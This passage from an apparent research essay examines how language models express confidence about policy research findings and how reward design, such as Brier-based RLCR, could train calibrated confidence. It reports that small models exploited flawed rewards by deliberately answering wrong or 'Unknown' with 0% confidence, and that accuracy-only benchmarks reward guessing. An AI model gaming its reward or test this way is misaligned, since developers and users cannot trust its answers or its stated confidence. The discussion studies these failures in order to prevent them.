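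The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score produces the same order. If "confident" means 90%, "hedged" means 60% and no answer counts as 50%, the scores are 0.01, 0.16, 0.25, 0.36 and 0.81. But a ranking isn't enough to determine when a model should hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the penalty for a confident error were small, a model could follow the ranking and still do best by always answering confidently.

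*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, a weaker kind of rule than "Do not lie". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later version, describes guidelines as defaults that users or developers can override. A user who seemed to want a short, firm answer might therefore get one that omits doubts about the finding.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the spec rests on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

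OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models fall short of these aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar warning about Claude.

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write both requirements into their contracts. Neither the order nor the budget office's guidance sets a numerical test of calibration.

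The companies and the government agree that models should be accurate and open about uncertainty. But a model could arguably satisfy all of them by answering, "Some studies find that minimum wages cost jobs, and others do not," which is accurate, shows that the evidence conflicts and favours neither side. Anthropic's rule against vagueness might not apply to this answer, because it covers deliberate vagueness and a model could write the sentence out of habit. The rule against conveying too little confidence is stricter, but enforcing it requires knowing how confident the model is.

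A developer that wants to look neutral also has a reason to avoid numbers on political topics. But a model can forecast a 70% chance that raising the minimum wage would cause some job losses without taking a position on whether to raise it, since that decision also depends on how much the higher pay is worth to the workers who keep their jobs.

### Summaries that broaden the finding

Models often overstate findings when summarising them. In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people, and newer models tended to overstate findings more than older ones. The original texts came from science and medical journals, so the rate may differ for policy research.

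Small changes in wording can broaden a finding. "Mentored teenagers in one city had fewer arrests" might become "mentoring reduces arrests", which drops the city and changes the past tense to the present. In the invented mentoring trial, that edit would replace a claim that warrants 75% confidence with one that warrants 60%.

Models can also repeat claims from retracted papers. In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model from 2024, about 61 such claims, ten times each. It gave a positive answer about two-thirds of the time. Retracted papers can still contain true claims, so not all of these answers were wrong. But a model that has learned the original paper and not the retraction notice will be too confident. The same can happen with failed replications, which usually get less attention than the original findings. A model with web access could find the newer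 evidence if it searched for it.

### Economic effects in a new setting

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise that the same policy can have different effects in different settings. Its dataset contains 10,490 findings that language models extracted from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each finding consists of a setting, a cause, an outcome and one of four results: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved about 87% of the findings in it that had passed the final filter, so some of the "correct" answers are probably wrong.

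The most relevant test used 415 pairs of related studies. For each pair, 19 models received the first study's result and predicted the second's. In one pair, the first study was a field experiment on insurance subsidies in Jiangxi, China, and the second covered a subsidised insurance exchange in the United States. The models were right 75% of the time on average, but only 44% of the time when the two studies had different results.

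That drop is less serious than it looks, because the two studies had the same result in 70% of pairs. A sensible forecaster should lean towards the first study's result, and will do worse when the two results differ. A model that always copied the first result would score 70% overall and zero on the pairs that differed. The average model beat copying by less than five percentage points, which is a better measure of how much the description of the setting helped it.

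Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time overall and 81% of the time on the exceptions, compared with 77% and 48% for GPT-5.2 and 79% and 66% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the correct answers could come from memory, because many of the papers, which date from 1991 to 2025, were probably in the training data. One question, for example, concerns Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey's minimum wage increase from $4.25 to $5.05, which produced one of the best-known findings in economics.

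Lee and colleagues also replaced the first study's result with a false one without telling the models, and average accuracy fell below 60%. A user who pastes in a press release that misreports a study could cause the same kind of error. Human experts may be no better at avoiding it. Three economists each answered ten of these questions and were right 23% of the time, compared with 50% for the commercial models on the same questions.

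The models were worst at predicting non-significant results. Across all the tests, they were right about only 19% of those, compared with 78% of significant increases and 64% of significant decreases. Because of publication bias, a model that always predicts a significant effect will usually be right about papers in leading journals, but it will be wrong much more often about the programmes a city council is considering. The benchmark is a little unfair, though, because a model that correctly predicts a small increase can be marked wrong if the study was too small to detect it.

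### Worded and internal confidence

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. When it picks from a fixed list of answers, these probabilities give a measure of its internal confidence, which researchers can compare with the confidence it states.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with internal probability in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed answers, such as judging grammar or answering general knowledge questions, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the rating and the internal probability was only 0.135, which means the rating accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the probability.

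Many models gave nearly every answer a high confidence rating. If a model rates its confidence at 8 or more on every question, readers can't use the ratings to tell which answers it is sure of and which are guesses. Adding approval or criticism to the prompt raised the ratings but didn't bring them closer to the models' internal probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the ratings with how often the models were right, using expected calibration error. This measure sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

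$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar{p}_k-\bar{y}_k\right|$$

Here group *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* answers, an average stated confidence of *p̄*ₖ and a share *ȳ*ₖ that are right. Models with extra training to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use, were worse calibrated, with an average error of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for models without that training. A model that claimed 90% confidence and was right about 61% of the time would have an error of 0.287.

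The models tested were openly available and answered questions with known answers, so the figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems or to policy claims. Even if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, it could still mislead users about policy claims. For example, a model trained mostly on favourable abstracts might assign a high probability to "nudges work well" and state it with matching confidence.

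The quality of an explanation is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage cut accuracy from about 59% to 46%, yet the models rated problems containing it as easier. Their explanations remained about as coherent, and the models were just as likely to repeat an answer when asked again. The problems required mathematical derivations rather than judgements about evidence. Still, people often add irrelevant details to policy questions, and a fluent answer won't show them that those details caused an error.

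### Three faults and how to measure them

No public benchmark appears to score how confidently models state policy claims across criminology, economics and education. EconCausal covers only economics and finance, and its main scores measure whether the model predicts the right result, not how sure it sounds. A broader benchmark would need to detect at least three faults, because a model could avoid one by committing another.

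A model that answers "Body cameras reduce police use of force" is stating a weak finding without qualification. To measure this fault, researchers could collect a model's answers about many claims that later trials tested. Readers who didn't know the results would estimate the probability that each answer conveys. If the answers conveyed an average probability of 85% and the trials supported only half the claims, the model would be overconfident by 35 percentage points.

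Hedging on a well-supported finding is the opposite fault from overstating a weak one. Most tests of hot spots patrols found less crime or disorder, so calling the evidence "mixed" understates it. An overall average can hide this fault, because overconfidence about weak claims can offset it. Researchers should score strong and weak claims separately and check how much more confidence the answers convey about the strong ones. A model that calls all evidence mixed would show no difference.

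The sentence about minimum wages is an example of **giving both sides without weights**. It lists two positions but doesn't help the reader judge how likely each is to be right. Researchers could test this by asking people to estimate the chance of a large job loss before and after reading the answer. If the estimates ranged from 5% to 60% beforehand and still do afterwards, the answer added nothing. Another test would give the model invented evidence, so that it can't rely on memory. In one version, nine large trials find a benefit and one small study doesn't. In the other, the studies split five to five. If the model writes nearly the same paragraph for both, it isn't taking the weight of the evidence into account.

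The table shows how much each fault could mislead a reader. The supported probabilities are the estimates given earlier for these policies, and the conveyed probabilities are guesses about how a typical reader would understand each answer. The squared gap between the two is the amount the answer adds to the reader's expected Brier score.

| Answer | Claim the reader cares about | Conveyed | Supported | Cost |
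|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Body cameras reduce police use of force" | Force will fall in a new city | 95% | 45% | 0.25 |
| "The evidence on hot spots patrols is mixed" | Crime will fall on the patrolled streets | 50% | 80% | 0.09 |
| "Some studies find job losses and others do not" | A 10% minimum wage rise will cause large losses | 50% | 7% | 0.18 |
| "Some studies find job losses and others do not" | A 10% minimum wage rise will cause any losses | 50% | 70% | 0.04 |

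The unweighted answer about minimum wages presents the two sides as equals, which makes large job losses seem as likely as not when they are unlikely. This does little harm to a reader who only wants to know whether any jobs will disappear, but much more to one worried about large losses.

The probabilities that the evidence supports would be the hardest part of a benchmark to agree on. New trials are the best test, but there are few. Graded reviews, such as those from CrimeSolutions and the Education Endowment Foundation, cover more programmes, but they can oversimplify, as CrimeSolutions did with the Rialto trial. A model scored against such a review would lose points for answering more carefully than the review did.

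A few screenshots of bad answers wouldn't show that a model has any of these faults. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish striking examples from patterns that predict how a model will respond to new prompts. When they had AI systems look for such patterns informally, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Testing each suspected pattern on fresh prompts, with a strict statistical threshold, lowered the false share to around their 10% target, but also reduced the number of true patterns found by 36% on average.

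### Words, numbers and trust

Even a model with a well-calibrated internal probability can mislead people through its choice of words. The UN's climate science panel has a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant in the panel's statements. People gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, though less so when the statement included the numerical range next to the phrase.

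Ambiguous words can change decisions. The programme in the planned mentoring trial had a 23% chance of paying for itself. Suppose a council will fund the trial if that chance is at least 20%. If an AI system calls success "unlikely", a councillor who takes that to mean 10% will vote against the trial, and one who reads the same forecast but takes it to mean 30% will vote for it.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that stating the uncertainty around a fact or figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed it in words instead of numbers. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and tested the common worry that admitting uncertainty makes people distrust the source.

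An AI system can help people answer more accurately by expressing doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. This benefit depends on the system expressing doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

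Researchers can test a model's percentages for calibration, which they can't do with "research suggests". The percentages can still be unreliable, as the high ratings in Zhang and colleagues' study show. A percentage can also look more precise than the evidence allows, so a model should usually round to the nearest five or ten percentage points and name the main reason for doubt.

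## Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

A language model's confidence percentages are more likely to be accurate if its training rewarded accuracy in them. In reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that earned high rewards more common. Researchers have designed rewards that are highest when a model states its true chance of being right. But calculating these rewards requires knowing the right answer, and nobody knows the right answer for most policy claims.

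### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

Training for reasoning usually gives a correct answer 1 point and any other answer 0. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.30 points by guessing and gets 0 for "I don't know". Its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so claiming 99% confidence earns the same reward as admitting to 30%. On policy questions, this reward favours unqualified answers. If body cameras have a 45% chance of reducing police use of force in a new city, a plain "no" scores highest on average.

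Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks score models on accuracy alone. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but over three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. A developer who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose o4-mini, the model that guesses more.

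Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 3 points therefore sets the threshold at 75%. When they told four leading models from 2025 that they would lose 3 or 9 points for errors, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

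### A reward that includes confidence

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward combines a point for correctness with a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is:

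$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

At a 60% chance of being right, saying 60% earns 0.6², or 0.36. Saying 95% earns 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24.

Damani and colleagues prove that, for any answer, the model's expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, because the last term is then zero. They also prove that if the model reports its confidence honestly, the answer most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because *p*² rises with *p*.

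Many other rewards for calibration lack the second property. With a Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The table shows average rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Response | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | Correctness and log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
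| Best answer, says 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Best answer, says 95% | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.24 | −0.63 |
| Deliberately wrong answer, says 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column replaces the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. It adds ln *q* to the reward when the answer is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. Suppose a model reports its true confidence, 10%. If the answer is right, the model gets 1 point for correctness but loses 2.30 for its low confidence, a total of −1.30. If the answer is wrong, it loses only 0.11, so the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the right one.

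RLCR avoids this because the Brier penalty is bounded. A right answer at 10% confidence scores 0.19, and a wrong one scores −0.01. At any given confidence, the Brier penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by at most 1, so one point for correctness is always enough to make up the difference. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus for correctness is enough at every level of confidence.

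Small models exploited these loopholes in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Training on either scoring rule alone drove one model's accuracy to almost zero. A version of RLCR with twice the Brier penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions in one dataset, and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. The model had learned to give up on some questions, sometimes answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Contested policy questions are hard, so a badly weighted reward could produce the same behaviour on them.

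### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. On standard HotpotQA questions, the model had a calibration error of 0.37 after right-or-wrong training and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% and 62.1%.

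Most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall rather than lowering it specifically on wrong answers. The model had a Brier score of 0.21 after RLCR, and would have scored about 0.24 if it had given every answer the average confidence of 62%.

RLCR also has the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues left out the analysis, the error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the request for analysis.

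On six unfamiliar sets of questions, in areas such as maths, science and general knowledge, the calibration error was 0.21 after RLCR and 0.46 after right-or-wrong training. That is a large improvement, but an error of 0.21 could still mean that answers given with 80% confidence are right 59% of the time. The model trained with RLCR also sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

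In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) retested RLCR on three models trained on maths and found errors of 0.20 to 0.28 on unfamiliar questions. Their method, which also asks for confidence in the reasoning, lowered these to between 0.16 and 0.19. However, its extra penalties mean that a model scores best by stating a confidence below its true chance of being right. If each penalty had a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by saying 48%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from offsetting overconfidence rather than from better judgement.

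### Users with different stakes

A council that would lose little from a failed programme might act on a 20% chance of success, while another might need 80%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried to train a model to adjust to such thresholds directly. They told it how confident it had to be before answering, and penalised errors more heavily when the threshold was high. The model declined to answer too often even when the threshold was zero, and hardly changed its behaviour as the threshold rose.

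They then asked the model for its confidence and averaged its reward over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. If every threshold is equally likely, this average is the same as the RLCR reward. A single honest probability therefore works for both cautious and adventurous users, as long as each applies their own threshold.

Developers can also choose whether to discourage overconfidence or underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that all favour honest confidence but differ in how steeply they penalise each error. In theory, all of these rewards lead to the same level of confidence, but training never removes every error, and models tended to err in the direction that the reward penalised less.

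### Several answers and chance outcomes

A single answer with a single confidence level suits a quiz better than a policy forecast. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained models to give several answers, each with its own confidence level, and averaged the Brier penalty across them. On a medical task with three diagnoses per patient, the multiple-answer model got an average of 0.77 diagnoses right, compared with 0.65 for a single-answer RLCR model run three times. But its first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

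The same format would suit the earlier forecast for a 10% rise in the minimum wage, which could become a 31% chance of no job loss, a 48% chance of a small loss and a 21% chance of a medium or large one. A reward based on all three probabilities would penalise a model that made large losses seem as likely as no losses.

Policy outcomes also depend partly on chance, unlike the answers to quiz questions. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the results of real biology experiments to train a model to estimate the probability that disabling one gene would strongly affect a cell. The logarithmic score was safe to use alone here because the event was fixed, so the model couldn't earn a high score by giving a wrong answer with near-zero confidence. The calibration error on new experiments was 0.04 or less with most training algorithms, but 0.29 with the standard version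 of GRPO, a popular algorithm.

GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. That division caused the overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Under the logarithmic score, raising the forecast slightly lowers the score four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it raises the score when the event does, which balances the four-to-one odds. But the rewards also vary about four times as much within the group when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss and the gain about equal. The model then does better by raising its forecast whenever the event is more likely than not. In a test with artificial data, the forecasts went to 1% or 99%.

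Removing the division, which Damani and colleagues had also left out, fixed the problem. A developer who rewards calibrated confidence but keeps the division could therefore train a model to be certain about policies with a 60% chance of working.

### What could replace the answer key

HotpotQA has a correct answer for every question, but no dataset records whether mentoring would reduce arrests in a particular city. A developer has to reward agreement with some other outcome instead, and the model will learn to predict that outcome even where it is wrong about the effect of mentoring.

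Replication results are the most direct test of published claims, but there are few of them. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* drew on a database of 341 claims from the major replication projects before 2019. SCORE added 274 more, and *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* used another 29. The total is about 640 outcomes, compared with the 20,000 questions Damani and colleagues used. New replications take a lot of work, and the Center for Open Science reports that SCORE as a whole involved 865 researchers.

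A replication result is also a noisy label, because the verdict depends on the measure of success. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how the usual measures perform at the sample sizes found in SCORE. They concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a verdict. For a true correlation of 0.10, the usual significance test performed well in replications with about 2,231 people, but the median replication had 556. At that size, about a third of such effects would fail to reach significance, and the model would learn to treat those true claims as false.

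Rewarding accurate forecasts of the replication's effect size would avoid the yes-or-no verdict. If a claim's true correlation is 0.10, a replication estimate of 0.07 would count as close to the truth, even if it wasn't statistically significant.

Results of pre-registered trials are easier to collect, since Vivalt obtained 1,459 usable questions from just 36 papers. The results also include many small and null effects. But questions from the same paper aren't independent, and nearly all the papers reported randomised trials. A model trained on these questions might learn to forecast short economics trials but remain overconfident about observational studies or national programmes.

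Expert panels and graded evidence reviews cover more policies, but training on them rewards a model for agreeing with experts. A model rewarded for matching the academics who forecast the effects of the government nudges would learn to predict an average effect of 4.0 percentage points, when the true average was 1.4. Surveys of economists are even less suitable, since the share of economists who agree with a claim isn't the probability that the claim is true.

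We also suggest that developers could train models on simulated literatures. Software would set a social programme's true average effect and how much it varies between cities. It would then simulate trials of different sizes, hide some disappointing results, and write abstracts for the rest. The model would read the abstracts and forecast the effect in a new simulated city. Because the software would set the true effect, it could score every forecast exactly. It could also produce as many examples as the developer wanted.

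The weakness of simulations is that the developer has to assume how strong publication bias is and how often programmes work. In the earlier example of 100 programmes, a significant benefit was real about 69% of the time if 10 of them worked and 90% of the time if 30 did. A simulation built on either assumption would teach the model the matching figure, and the model would look perfectly calibrated within that simulation. An equal mix of the two would teach about 84%, which would be wrong in both cases unless the abstracts contained clues about which one applied. Simulations are better for teaching how bias works than how common it is. For example, they can teach that ten small significant trials deserve less trust than one large one.

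### What wrong labels teach

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong at random, so that some true claims count as false and some false ones as true. For a claim with a probability *p* of being true and an error rate *e*, the confidence that earns the highest reward is:

$$q^* = p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

If 10% of training labels are wrong at random, a model scores best by giving 74% confidence to a claim that is 80% likely to be true (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). Its confidence in a 95% claim drops to 86%, while its confidence in a 50% claim stays at 50%, so random errors make the model too cautious. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors could affect a model's confidence in this way. Testing the model on labels with the same errors won't reveal the problem, because 74% of the claims it gives 74% confidence will have the label "true". A developer who knows the error rate can correct the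 model's answer by subtracting that rate and dividing by one minus twice the rate, which gives (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80.

Errors that mostly go in one direction do more damage. If replications detect 66% of true effects and pass 2.5% of false ones, a claim that is 80% likely to be true has only a 53% chance of replicating. The 53% is the right forecast of the replication, but if the developer treats the result as proof of whether the claim is true, the model will learn to assign the claim a 53% probability of being true instead of 80%.

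Training on labels taken from papers would make a model overconfident. Suppose a developer turns each published claim into a question and uses the paper's own result as the answer. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, an estimated 89.6% of claims were significant, so a model trained this way would learn an average confidence of about 90%. On the claims SCORE tested, about half of which replicated, a constant confidence of 90% would have a Brier score of about 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%.

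The developer might not notice the error, because the model would be well calibrated on any new set of published papers. Collecting a million more papers would only make the error more consistent. A scoring rule rewards accurate predictions of the labels, so it can't correct for bias in which results were published.

### A possible combination

Each source could have a different role, though this too is a proposal, and none of the training studies described above tested it on policy claims. A developer could start with simulated literatures that cover a wide range of assumptions, so that the model learns to look for signs of selection. The developer could then train the model to forecast the results of registered trials before they appear, rewarding forecasts of effect sizes rather than verdicts. The model could also read expert opinions as evidence, but they would not affect its reward.

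The developer would keep replication results for testing. About 640 results are few for training, but enough to show whether a model has any skill. If a model forecast as well as SCORE's human groups, about 125 replications would give an 80% chance of showing that its Brier score was better than the score from always saying 50%. If it only matched the median forecast in SCORE, the same test would need about 560.

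### Would the model hedge, copy or fail to adapt?

RLCR penalises needless hedging as well as overconfidence. If a model states 50% confidence in an answer that has an 80% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.55, compared with 0.64 if it states 80%. This addresses the objection that a model penalised for overconfidence will hedge everything. The model that Wu and colleagues trained with explicit thresholds did something similar when it declined too many questions.

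The incentive is much weaker for policy claims, because they are harder to predict. Forecasting as well as the human groups would improve the Brier score by only about 0.05 over always saying 50%, and forecasting at the SCORE median by about 0.01. Training might stall near the base rate, especially if noisy labels pull forecasts towards 50%. To find out, researchers could compare a model's resolution on the reserved replications before and after training. If calibration error and resolution both fall, the model has learned to hedge. If resolution stays the same or rises, the objection fails, even if most forecasts remain between 30% and 70%.

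A model might also **copy the consensus**, since some views are far more common than others in its training text. Copying is sometimes right, because the consensus usually reflects some evidence. Rewards based on expert ratings never penalise copying, while rewards based on outcomes penalise it only where the consensus turns out to be wrong.

Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to match expert ratings and another to predict trial results. Both would then forecast new trials for which experts had already recorded predictions. If combining the second copy's forecasts with the average expert forecast is more accurate than using the expert average alone, that copy has learned something beyond the consensus. If not, the objection is right, and asking the experts would be just as good.

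The best-supported objection is that calibration may not transfer from quizzes to policy. Results so far depend on the model and the task. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on HotpotQA with a Brier penalty on every confidence level they might state, weighted by how likely they were to state it. On four other sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.13 for a Llama model, but only from 0.31 to 0.25 for a Qwen model. Wu and colleagues had more success with a small model trained only on maths. It was about as well calibrated on factual questions as Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, much larger models from 2025, although it answered far fewer of them correctly.

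All of these tests used questions with known answers. A model might learn to notice when it is struggling to recall a date or finish a proof, but it may not notice any similar difficulty when it reads ten favourable abstracts and the unfavourable ones are missing. The experiments on genes suggest that the solution is to train on the right kind of outcomes, but the model was tested only on more experiments of the same type.

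A direct test would use three copies of one model. The first would get no calibration training, the second would get RLCR on maths and trivia, and the third would learn from trial results in economics and education. All three would then forecast the results of unpublished criminology trials. If the second copy did no better than the first, general calibration training would be of little use for policy. If the third did clearly better than both, a developer could use outcomes from well-studied fields to improve forecasts in a field with very few of its own, such as criminology. If it didn't, each field would need its own outcomes for training.
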